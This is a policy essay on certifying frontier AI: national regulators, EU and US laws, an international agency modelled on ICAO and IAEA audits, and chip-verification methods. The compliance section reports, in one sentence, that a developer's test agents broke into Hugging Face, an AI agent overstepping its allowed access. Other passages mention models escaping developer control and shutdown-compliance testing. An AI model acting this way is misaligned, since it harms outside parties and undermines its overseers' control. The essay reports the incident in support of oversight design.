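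The convention deals with oversight in only a few articles. Article 13 requires the competent authorities to set requirements against unauthorised access to robots that could seriously injure or kill people, such as surgical robots and driverless vehicles, and to check compliance. Article 16 gives the authorities access to the black box on terms set by national law. Article 31 requires AI developers to presume that their technology is dangerous until someone proves otherwise, but the convention does not specify who would judge the proof or what the developer may do in the meantime. It contains no certification scheme. Article 41 calls for new international institutions, both governmental and private, but gives them no powers.

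Article 9 would be more useful to a certifier. It provides that people should face no greater risk from a process involving robots than from the same process without them. An examiner could apply this to driverless taxis by comparing their injuries per kilometre with those of human drivers on the same roads. The rule is less useful for a frontier model that does things no human process has done before. Article 3 leaves the meaning of "robot" to each country's ordinary usage, so the same machine might need supervision in one state party but not in another.

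In Realnoe Vremya's *We must not allow to destroy mankind*, Neznamov said he did not expect the UN to adopt the text unchanged. The draft had gone to the State Duma (the lower house of Russia's parliament), the Foreign Ministry and Russia's representative at the UN. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC, 2019) held a discussion of it in May 2019. Ilya Rogachev of the Foreign Ministry warned that states might find it hard to agree on universal rules so close to their national interests, since they were studying robots and AI as weapons. The participants found no consensus on terminology. The drafters planned to revise the convention, but no group of states has turned it into a treaty.

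Russia moved to softer measures. In August 2020 a government order approved a policy concept for regulating AI and robotics until 2024. In December 2024 an industry group, the AI Alliance (2024), presented guidelines, which companies could sign, for general-purpose robots.

### Certification and audit laws in 2026

The EU has the most developed certification law. *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Gasser, 2024) describes the AI Act as a pyramid of risks, with stricter requirements for more dangerous uses. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The provider carries out this assessment itself for most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring and marking exams. A private certifier called a notified body examines certain biometric systems, as well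 as AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Its certificates last at most four or five years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under different rules, and their developers do not need a certificate before release. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, have a model evaluated and order a developer to withdraw it. As a result, a program that marks exams needs a conformity assessment before anyone sells it, while the frontier model underneath it does not. A convention concerned with catastrophic risk should instead require the frontier model to be assessed before release.

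The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, because the technical standards were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act empowers the Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that in early December three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress or in draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much a developer would have to do before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, because developers would need the regulator's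 approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. As introduced in July, it would have required risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place and set no binding federal safety standards.

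Illinois has gone further than Congress. Its SB 315, which became law in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits, which begin in 2028, would test a developer's conduct, but the developer would not need an auditor's permission to release a model.

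| Law or proposal | Who examines | Approval before release | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider; a notified body for some products | Conformity assessment required | Law since 2024, with duties starting in stages |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer; the AI Office can evaluate too | None | Duties in effect since August 2025 |
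| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | None | Signed; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors in the July version | None, but the government could block a dangerous model | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Required for advanced models | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The government could block a dangerous model | Discussion draft |

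Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law is worthwhile only if it replaces the state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. He was responding to Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The patchwork does cost companies money, but removing the state laws risks leaving little in their place. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

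A convention would strengthen the case for some federal law. Other countries would hold the United States responsible for every developer on its territory, including those in US states with no AI law. A federal minimum that states could exceed would meet that responsibility without cancelling the audits in Illinois.

### One body or several

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue for regulating AI as a technology as well as in its particular applications. Their argument suits frontier models, whose dangers are not confined to any one industry. A medical or aviation regulator, for example, has no reason to check whether a model can escape its developer's control.

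Existing regulators know more about the places where people use AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, points out that the Federal Trade Commission and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already have some authority over AI, so a new agency would need clear boundaries and might have to take over some of their work. At the Russian discussion in 2019, the philosopher Elena Seredkina cited Germany, which has made separate rules for particular technologies such as driverless vehicles.

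It makes most sense for the national body to oversee models and for industry regulators to oversee their uses. For a hospital's diagnostic program built on a frontier model, for example, the national body would examine the model for dangerous capabilities, and the medical regulator would check whether the program reads scans accurately enough. If the national body found a fault in the model, it would warn every regulator whose industry uses the model. It would be doing the job Calo had in mind for his commission, and would also have its own powers over training and release.

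A small state party with no frontier developer would not need its own examiners. It could give the convention's duties to an existing regulator, accept certificates from a country it trusts, and keep the legal power to inspect data centres on its territory. The inspection power matters most, because a developer might build its next data centre in such a country to escape strict rules elsewhere.

### Keeping rule-makers and certifiers apart

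Scherer proposed putting policy and certification in one agency. Examiners see firsthand where the rules fail, and in a single agency they can easily tell the people who write them. The disadvantage is that the agency would also investigate its own certification decisions. When a victim won a negligence case over the design of a certified system, Scherer would have the agency publish a report like those of the National Transportation Safety Board on American air crashes. But the Board is independent of the regulator that certifies aircraft. An agency reviewing its own decision might find it convenient to blame the developer alone.

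An outside investigator would solve this problem without splitting the agency. There is a better case for splitting an agency that also promotes the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided it in 1974, after critics complained that it neglected safety. Calo's commission would have both funded robotics research and advised on risks. An adviser can do both without harm, but if a government later gave the commission the power to certify, it should move the research funding to another body.

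### Public or private certifiers

A government that cannot hire enough examiners can let private firms do the work. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. The government would decide what results it wanted and license the regulators, who would compete to find good ways of achieving those results. Hadfield and Clark think that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write the requirements themselves, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public.

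The Cato Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a related design. Independent technical organisations would write and update the standards, and accredited evaluators would test frontier models before and after release. A self-regulatory organisation, supervised by a federal agency, could demand repairs or recommend that a model lose its certification. This system could adapt faster than ordinary regulation, as long as the agency had enough experts of its own to notice when the evaluators were wrong.

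Private certifiers have a conflict of interest if the company they examine chooses and pays them. This system failed in Europe when TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV's inspectors announced all eight of their visits between 1998 and 2008 and did not discover the fraud. The AI Act relies on the same type of certifier.

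Public certification can also fail if the regulator leaves the work to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. A scheme's independence therefore depends less on how many officials are on the public payroll than on who picks the examiners and who can dismiss them. A national body could collect the fees from developers and assign the examiners itself, so that strict examiners would not lose customers. It could also repeat a sample of the private examinations without warning.

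### Capture, understaffing and delay

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable because the companies have most of the data and employ most of the experts. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* recounts that in 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license the most capable AI projects and could withdraw a licence. He may have been sincere, but a large company can afford a licence more easily than a new rival can. The body can limit this advantage by keeping small developers below the threshold. It can also reduce the risk of capture by publishing the reasons for its decisions and making officials wait before they join a company they have examined.

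Scherer notes that terms of office that protect officials from political pressure also distance them from voters. He therefore proposes that the legislature set the goals and leave judgements about particular systems to the specialists.

Specialists are hard to hire. Scherer expected that, while a technology was new, the few people who understood it could earn much more in private companies. He also warned that experts in current AI might struggle to assess later systems. For frontier models, at least, the number of specialists needed is manageable. Suppose each examination takes eight specialists six weeks, and six developers each release five models a year. The 30 examinations would take 1,440 person-weeks, or about a year's work for 33 people. Most governments with a frontier developer could pay 33 people well if the law exempted them from civil service salaries. A body that also examined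 ordinary AI products would need far more staff, which is another reason to leave those products to sector regulators.

Six weeks is still a long time in an industry where a new model can replace the last within three months. Writing rules takes even longer, because a US federal agency has to prepare an analysis, get White House approval and invite public comment. Scherer warned that by the time a rule took effect, the product might already have hurt people or become obsolete. He would let the board change its testing requirements immediately, then hold a public consultation and a vote to ratify the change. A national body should have the same power over compute thresholds, at least to tighten them.

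The law also has to settle what happens when an examination runs late. Automatic approval could reward a developer for flooding the body with paperwork, while automatic refusal could let an understaffed body halt an industry without making a decision. For most products, automatic approval does less damage because the body can recall a faulty product later. Only automatic refusal is safe for the release of a frontier model's weights, which cannot be recalled, and the developer should then be able to ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date.

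## Designing the international agency and its certificates

An international agency could certify individual models, the companies that develop them, or the states that regulate those companies. The choice determines how many certificates the agency must issue, how many secrets its staff learn, and how much a certificate reveals about any one model.

### Models, developers or states

Certifying models is the most direct approach. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a treaty body under the United Nations that would test every artificial general intelligence before anyone could deploy it. A system would have to keep to its ethical constraints in more than 99.99 percent of 10,000 test scenarios, which means all 10,000, obey every emergency shutdown command and spend at least three months under observation. By the 3/n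 rule, even a perfect record would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below 0.03 percent, three times what the standard allows. A larger test could establish a lower rate, but the agency would have to repeat it for each new version, and its staff would need close access to some of the most valuable models in the world.

Certifying developers would take fewer examinations. Auditors could check a company's security, its own use of unreleased models and its procedure for halting a launch. International staff would still spend weeks inside companies whose methods rival governments would like to copy.

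Certifying states keeps the agency's staff furthest from developers' secrets. Only a few states have frontier developers, so the agency could examine each state thoroughly. But if the agency only reads a state's laws and interviews its regulators, it may never learn that the regulators approved a dangerous model.

Some designs combine these approaches. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes that the agency accredit the national bodies that license developers, issue licences itself in countries without such a body, and monitor both states and companies. For a first convention, certifying states is the most practical basis, provided the agency can reopen a sample of each national body's decisions so that it doesn't rely on paperwork alone.

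### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. They chose this approach mainly to protect industrial secrets, since an inspector judging a frontier model may have to learn its algorithms, how its developer prepared the data, and its training settings. Each government could also choose its own legal means of meeting the standards.

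Trager and colleagues limited the scheme to civilian AI partly because they expected serious risks to appear first in private companies, which were spending far more than governments. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They also thought arms control would take too long, and that civilian rules could test monitoring methods that armed forces might later accept. These are good reasons to begin with civilian AI. An applicant should at least declare how much computing capacity it has excluded as military, to limit abuse of the exemption.

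The organisation would write its standards with national regulators, companies and academics. Some standards, such as a test of whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, need little secret knowledge. Others, such as compute thresholds, need a great deal, because setting them well requires knowing how efficient the best algorithms are. If the organisation learned of an algorithm that cut the necessary compute tenfold, its offices would become a target for spies. Trager and colleagues suggest two partial solutions. Regulators can estimate efficiency from a model's training compute and test scores without seeing the algorithm. The organisation can also consider a standard that a state recommends without the technical explanation, although other members would have less reason to accept it.

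Besides checking a state's statutes and its capacity to enforce them, the organisation would probably judge results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does for money laundering. FATF rates countries on 11 outcomes as well as on compliance with its 40 recommendations. The share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but trends in money laundering are so hard to measure that the increase is weak evidence of how much laundering the rules prevented. The organisation would have the same problem with AI, because a country that reports no illegal training runs may have an excellent regulator or one that doesn't look for them.

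A state would keep its certificate only while it maintained "full compliance". In the stricter version of the plan, it could also lose its certificate if it stopped restricting trade with uncertified states. Full compliance is a poor condition because hardly any state would meet it, so auditors would have to fail almost everyone or overlook faults. FATF avoids this problem by putting countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, depending on how serious the weaknesses are. An AI agency needs similar steps between a full certificate and none.

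### Aviation's standards and the duty to report differences

ICAO's governing council adopts aviation standards and attaches them to the Chicago Convention of 1944 as annexes. ICAO calls a specification a standard if it considers uniform application necessary for the safety or regularity of flights, and a recommended practice if it considers uniform application only desirable. Standards apply by default, but under Article 38 of the convention, a state that finds it impracticable to follow one, or thinks it needs a different rule, may depart from it if it notifies ICAO immediately.

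An AI convention could use the same rule where states can safely differ. A state that wanted developers to report training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁴ would file the difference, and other states could consider this before relying on its licences. The convention should not allow differences on its central duties, such as examining a frontier model before its developer publishes the weights.

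In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, credits Article 38 with creating a culture of compliance that depends on states seeing one another's conduct. But in 2013, ICAO's own *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* called the reporting of differences "far from satisfactory". Most of the states that failed to report had no working procedure for doing so, and many could not keep up with the number of amendments. ICAO was also slow to publish the differences that states had reported, in some cases taking an average of 22 months after an amendment applied.

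Reporting has since improved, but slowly. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, just over 60 percent of audited states had an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. An AI agency could avoid some of these problems by publishing each notice when it arrives and changing its standards on fixed dates. Developers would release several generations of frontier models during a 22-month delay.

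### What aviation audits show about compliance

Because states are unreliable reporters of their own shortcomings, ICAO also audits them. In the 2022–2024 round its auditors used 790 standard questions about a state's laws, staff, licensing, inspections and accident investigations. The state's score is

satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

Each unsatisfactory answer produces a finding, which ICAO closes only after verifying evidence that the state has fixed the problem. Among the 159 states with data, the average score rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024, though some parts of the score improved more than others.

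| What ICAO assessed | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Continuing inspections | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

States are much better at passing laws than at making airlines correct faults. A government can copy another country's statute in a few months, but enforcing it requires trained staff and the will to punish a national airline. ICAO found that about 40 percent of states had no working procedure for fines, restrictions or suspensions when an airline failed to correct a fault in time. An AI agency should expect the same pattern and give more weight to enforcement than to legislation.

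A certificate should expire, because states can also get worse. When ICAO compared successive audits, it found that 50 scores had risen, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of 15.3. ICAO's results have no expiry date, though its *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that officials see a need to consider time limits. ICAO carried out only 20 audit activities in 2025, and another seven were postponed. At that rate it would take almost ten years to reach each of its 193 members once. An AI agency could visit states every year or two only if it concentrated on those with frontier developers or very large data centres.

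Flying has still become far safer. Trager and colleagues count 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, when airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. ICAO credits its audits along with better technology and other safety measures, and nobody can separate their effects. The audits also rely heavily on national regulators for enforcement. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign authorities itself and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

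### One state goes through certification

Suppose a state called Arvenia has one frontier developer, two large data centres and a national body with 40 posts. It applies for a certificate by sending the agency its AI law, a list of differences from the standards, a register of licence holders and an index of the 60 licensing decisions its national body made in the past two years. It also declares the computing capacity it has excluded as military. The agency has 200 standard questions, of which 180 apply to Arvenia.

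The agency's lawyers review the statute from their own offices. They find that the national body can forbid the release of a model but cannot stop a training run. They include this in the report as a finding, even though Arvenia's officials say the developer would stop if asked.

A team of auditors then visits the national body for two weeks and finds that only 28 of its 40 posts are filled. The auditors also watch examiners test a model, and they record as another finding that the tests run on the developer's own computers, where the company could read the questions.

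Next, the team draws 20 of the 60 decisions at random and reads the complete files. If the national body had mishandled six of the 60, a sample of 20 would miss all six only about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for a sample of ten. But if it had mishandled only one, a sample of 20 would have a one in three chance of including it. The auditors therefore also read every file on the developer's most capable models. In two cases the national body renewed a licence without repeating the tests, even though the developer had changed the weights.

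Arvenia gives satisfactory answers to 153 of the 180 questions, a score of 85 percent, which would be well above average in aviation. Because a high score can still hide a fatal weakness, the agency treats some questions as essential, and a state that fails any of them cannot get a full certificate. ICAO similarly marks some of its questions as priorities because a bad answer suggests an urgent danger. Arvenia has failed three essential questions, on its power to stop training, the secrecy of its tests and its handling of updates.

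The agency issues a conditional certificate for one year. Arvenia's national body must repeat the two examinations within 60 days and run future tests on computers it controls. Parliament has six months to pass a law granting the missing power. Until then the developer may keep selling its current models abroad, but agency staff must observe the examination of any new one. If Arvenia lacks the expertise, other members can lend it. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained the country's staff on site.

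At renewal the agency reads the amended law, inspects the new computers and draws a fresh sample of decisions rather than relying on promises. If the law, computers and decisions are satisfactory, it issues a full certificate for two years. A serious incident, a deep cut in the national body's budget or the arrival of a second frontier developer would bring the next review forward. If parliament has not amended the law, the agency suspends the certificate for new models first and for existing ones three months later, after giving the government a chance to reply. It would suspend everything at once only if Arvenia had hidden an incident or shut the auditors out.

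Trager and colleagues would allow a smaller country to have the agency monitor its companies directly, and these inspections may be more credible than the country's own. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's work to lift inspection, where a notice from the lift's owner would inspire less confidence than one from an outside inspector. But an agency that both monitored a country's companies and certified the country would be judging its own work, so auditors from outside the agency should review those cases.

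### The agency's organs

The agency needs an assembly of all state parties to approve the budget, admit members and elect a smaller council. The council would adopt standards and supervise the secretariat, the permanent staff who carry out audits and issue certificates. Neither the assembly nor the council should vote on individual certificates, because governments would trade favours.

A scientific panel should estimate risks without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Scientists can say whether a model has a 1 percent or a 5 percent chance of helping someone start an epidemic, but they have no special authority to decide that 1 percent is tolerable for everyone else. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a scientific commission to assess how dangerous different types of model are and a political council to set the limits. Where the estimates varied, regulators would act on the most cautious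 reasonable one.

The dispute body would hear appeals from states that think the agency has wrongly refused or suspended their certificates. Christoph proposes mediation, then arbitration lasting at most 60 days, then a tribunal of nine judges with staggered six-year terms. Disputes about immediate danger would get a hearing within 48 hours. The adjudicator in the CIGI paper is weaker in one respect. It would send findings and recommended penalties to the council, so a government with allies there might lose its case and still avoid a penalty. The tribunal's decision on a certificate should be final, and a suspension on safety grounds should stay in force during the appeal.

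The court also has to be able to keep working when countries disagree over appointing judges. At the World Trade Organization, the United States blocked new appointments to the appeals body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. An AI convention could prevent this by keeping judges in office until their successors take over.

Emergencies need faster procedures than any of these. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* describes a body led at first by the European Union, with a rapid-response unit and a scientific crisis board that could meet within hours. Christoph would let the council's chair and two deputies order the shutdown of a dangerous system, subject to review by the full council within 48 hours. Few governments would let three foreign officials switch off a system that runs their hospitals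 or banks, but they might accept a two-day order that applies only to training or to models not yet in public use.

### Voting, money, staff and secrecy

Huang's design is an intergovernmental body for civilian AI that builds on the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The four designs leave many practical questions open, as the table shows.

| | Christoph | CIGI paper | Huang | Bayer |
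|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Weighted by tier; no vetoes in the council | A "globally representative process", without a formula | Equal votes for states in the main organs; special rules for subsidiary bodies | Equal representation for states, companies, researchers and civil society |
| Money | 70 percent of core budget from states; the rest from company partnerships and investments | Not settled | Advanced states pay into a technology fund | Not settled |
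| Staff and experts | Background checks; auditors rotate every two years | A separate scientific commission | Standing committees of safety specialists | Rotating seats and open nominations to working groups |
| Secrecy | Regular public reports, with sensitive technical details removed | Not settled | Not settled | Public audit results and enforcement decisions |

Christoph's voting system looks generous to the leading AI states. Each gets 100 base votes, while states in the middle tier get 50 and the rest get 25. Companies and civil society share 200. But suppose five states are in the top tier, 40 in the middle and 148 in the bottom. The total is

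(5 × 100) + (40 × 50) + (148 × 25) + 200 = 6,400 votes.

The five leaders would have less than 8 percent of the votes and the bottom tier 58 percent. The real distribution of power would therefore depend on the extra votes that the top tier gets for technological contributions and the middle tier gets for population. Christoph says that no member or coalition may cast more than 40 percent of the votes, but that important decisions need two-thirds. Read literally, these rules would block every important decision, because any two-thirds majority is a coalition with more than 40 percent. The limit could work if it applied only to single states and declared blocs.

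Equal votes, as in Huang's plan, would give poorer countries real influence, but the states with frontier developers might refuse to join. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, with the seats changing hands as countries advance. An AI council could combine such seats with elected ones for other regions. Bayer would let states veto the founding standards but not technical enforcement, and the same limit would make sense for certificates. An auditor's decision could stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to reverse it and published their reasons. The state under review would not be allowed to vote.

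Huang would also create an advisory council in which governments, developers and affected communities had an equal voice. The idea is adapted from the International Labour Organization, where each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the conference. Governments therefore hold half the votes there, although Huang says the three groups have one vote each. An equal split would be more radical than this precedent, but less worrying in a council that only advises.

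Taking companies' money threatens the agency's independence more than taking their advice. Christoph proposes that leading technology companies match the major AI powers' payments into a fund that would finance, among other things, the system for tracking computing power. The companies would then pay half the cost of monitoring themselves, and could threaten to stop paying. National bodies could raise the same money without that threat by charging developers a compulsory fee based on their compute. The agency should also limit any one government's share of the budget, as the UN does at 22 percent. It should keep Huang's technology fund separate from the audit budget, so that no government can trade a grant for a lenient audit.

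Skilled auditors will be hard to find. ICAO reports that 45 percent of states cannot ensure that their aviation and accident authorities attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because industry pays more. ICAO borrows some of its own auditors from member states. In 2026 it trained more than 110 auditors to recognise when a safety process exists on paper but has little effect in practice. AI auditors would need the same skill. Christoph proposes moving them out every two years, but this would lose many of them just as they had learned it. It would be better to keep them and change the countries they audit. No auditor should examine their own country or a recent employer.

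The IAEA offers a useful precedent for protecting secrets. After inspectors discovered hidden nuclear sites in Iraq in the 1990s, the IAEA began to use intelligence from member states. It made staff sign confidentiality agreements, limited access to a few people, punished leaks and let governments brief the director general privately. An AI agency could also require auditors to read licensing files only in the national body's offices and take away only their findings. Christoph wants a public collection of test results and methods, but a developer could train a model on published tests, so the agency should publish a test only after it has stopped using it.

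### Objections to the agency's certificates

Powerful states might get certificates whatever the auditors find. If the agency denied a certificate to the United States or China, it could lose one of its largest contributors, and other members might have to restrict trade with a country they depend on. Auditors would be tempted to describe a serious fault as a minor one. Random sampling, a fixed list of essential questions and a council without vetoes would make it harder to do so. Members could also keep their own checks on foreign regulators, as the American aviation authority does. These measures would not fully remove the problem, because the agency needs both countries more than either needs the agency. But if the agency publishes its answer to each question, other governments can see where it has been lenient and decide how far to trust the certificate.

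Companies could gain control less visibly, because the agency would need their experts to help write the standards. Christoph relies on these experts too heavily, putting researchers from companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind on a board that approves research proposals, which could include proposals from their rivals. Bayer would let companies help regulate access to models but would not let them define the risk categories alone, and would add public comment periods and a right of appeal. The Forest Stewardship Council balances interests by giving its environmental, social and economic chambers equal votes. It would be simpler for an AI agency to let company experts give evidence in public but not vote on standards or certificates.

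Dependence on companies can also limit what an agency sees, as Bayer's certificates show. Her organisation would certify the APIs (connections that let one program use another) through which customers reach high-risk models, and could remove offenders from its register. It could therefore quickly penalise a company that sells access online, but it would have no control over a model that people can download or that its developer uses only internally, a gap Bayer partly acknowledges.

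Even an agency that certifies only states could leak sensitive information. Some governments are thought to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear technology, and an AI agency's auditors would see at least some of the files on frontier models. Thieves could also learn from its reports which national bodies store model weights badly. The agency could announce immediately that a security finding exists and publish the details once the state has fixed the problem. States will still withhold some information, as Trager and colleagues expect, and standards that depend on it will be weaker, but giving inspectors full access to every laboratory would create a much larger risk of leaks.

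A certificate could also make people feel safer than they are. Buyers might take a state's certificate to mean that every model from that country is safe, when the agency has checked only how the country supervises its developers. With today's tests, even an excellent national body could approve a dangerous model. The agency should therefore certify "adequate oversight" instead of "safe AI", print the expiry date and unresolved findings on the certificate, and name the risks that no current test can rule out.

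## Checking that states comply

To catch a government that is hiding something, the agency needs evidence the government does not control. Auditors who examined how well Arvenia's national body supervised the two data centres Arvenia had declared would not learn about a third that the government had kept off the list.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the chips at a declared site do the work the operator declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the same chips also do something undeclared? And does the state have large groups of chips it never declared? A cheating state will break the rules wherever inspectors are least likely to notice, so even excellent checks at declared sites achieve little if inspectors can't find the undeclared sites.

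A declaration must cover more than the amount of computing. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board includes a model's capabilities and whether its developer tested it properly. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), the AI auditor Anna August says audits should cover test environments as well as released products. August writes that OpenAI's own teams had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned that the company's test agents had broken into Hugging Face.

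### How nuclear and chemical inspectors work

Under a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, a state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements. The material unaccounted for over a period is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If inspectors measure 541 kg, 9 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb, so it would want an explanation, even though the gap might only be measurement error.

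The IAEA uses cameras and seals to monitor facilities between inspectors' visits. According to the annotations to the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors also check a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes.

Checking a state's accounts cannot reveal material that the state never declared, as the hidden sites in Iraq had shown. In response, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and the factories that make centrifuge parts. It must also admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The inspectors can wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which may remain after the equipment is removed. As of June 2025, 144 states allowed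 such visits. Even so, as Baker and colleagues note, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, adds challenge inspections, in which any state party can demand an inspection of any site in another, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state can protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or negotiating which rooms the inspectors enter. In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested such an inspection. Governments may have feared being embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, or facing a demand for an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody knows how well the procedure would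 work.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the nuclear tools one by one as possible models for AI. Nuclear accounting methods carry over fairly well, because inspectors can count chips much as they weigh plutonium. But chips, unlike nuclear material, leave no residue for inspectors to find after they are removed, and the same chip can do permitted and forbidden work on the same day. An AI agency would therefore have to account for how states use their chips as well as where the chips are.

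### Methods proposed for AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also estimate how soon such methods could be ready. The table combines their estimates with those of Baker and colleagues and with more recent findings on satellites.

| Method | What it shows | How intrusive it is | Readiness |
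|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns the chips and where they should be | Low: sales and location records | Under a year to set up; tracing existing chips takes longer |
| Site visits and cameras | Whether declared chips are there | Moderate: foreigners enter the building | Now, if states admit inspectors |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Low, once installed | At least two years |
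| Satellite images | Large data centres | Very low: no entry or consent needed | Now, for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Electricity records | Heavy, steady power use | Moderate: needs the utility's records | Now, but other industries look similar |
| Sensors outside the chips, with repeat runs | What the chips computed | High, unless a secure site protects the data | Months for simple devices; years for a full system |
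| Records signed by the chips | Which model, code and data the chips used | Potentially low, if the data stay encrypted | Several years for new, secure chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | High for the staff | Now, but reliability is uncertain |

### Counting declared chips

The draft on If Anyone Builds It would give states 120 days to register every cluster above its size limit, with the type, number and location of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips, so that inspectors could watch. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction, so that a state could not report chips as scrap and keep using them.

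Inspectors don't have to count every chip. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere. If the inspectors pick 60 entries from the register at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

If the state has moved only 50 chips, the same sample has a 26 percent chance of finding a gap, and inspectors would need to check almost 600 chips to get back to 95 percent. Sampling therefore works well for detecting large diversions but poorly for enforcing a limit as low as 16 chips. Cameras and seals would have to detect smaller diversions.

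States have accepted this kind of intrusion before, even from rivals. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of certain former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the factories. Harack and colleagues advise states not to put AI data centres next to advanced military equipment, so that visits are less sensitive.

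Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. But a chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough against a capable state. They suggest enclosing the chip in a tamper-proof case that contains a separate secure processor. This would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and fit.

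### Searching for undeclared sites

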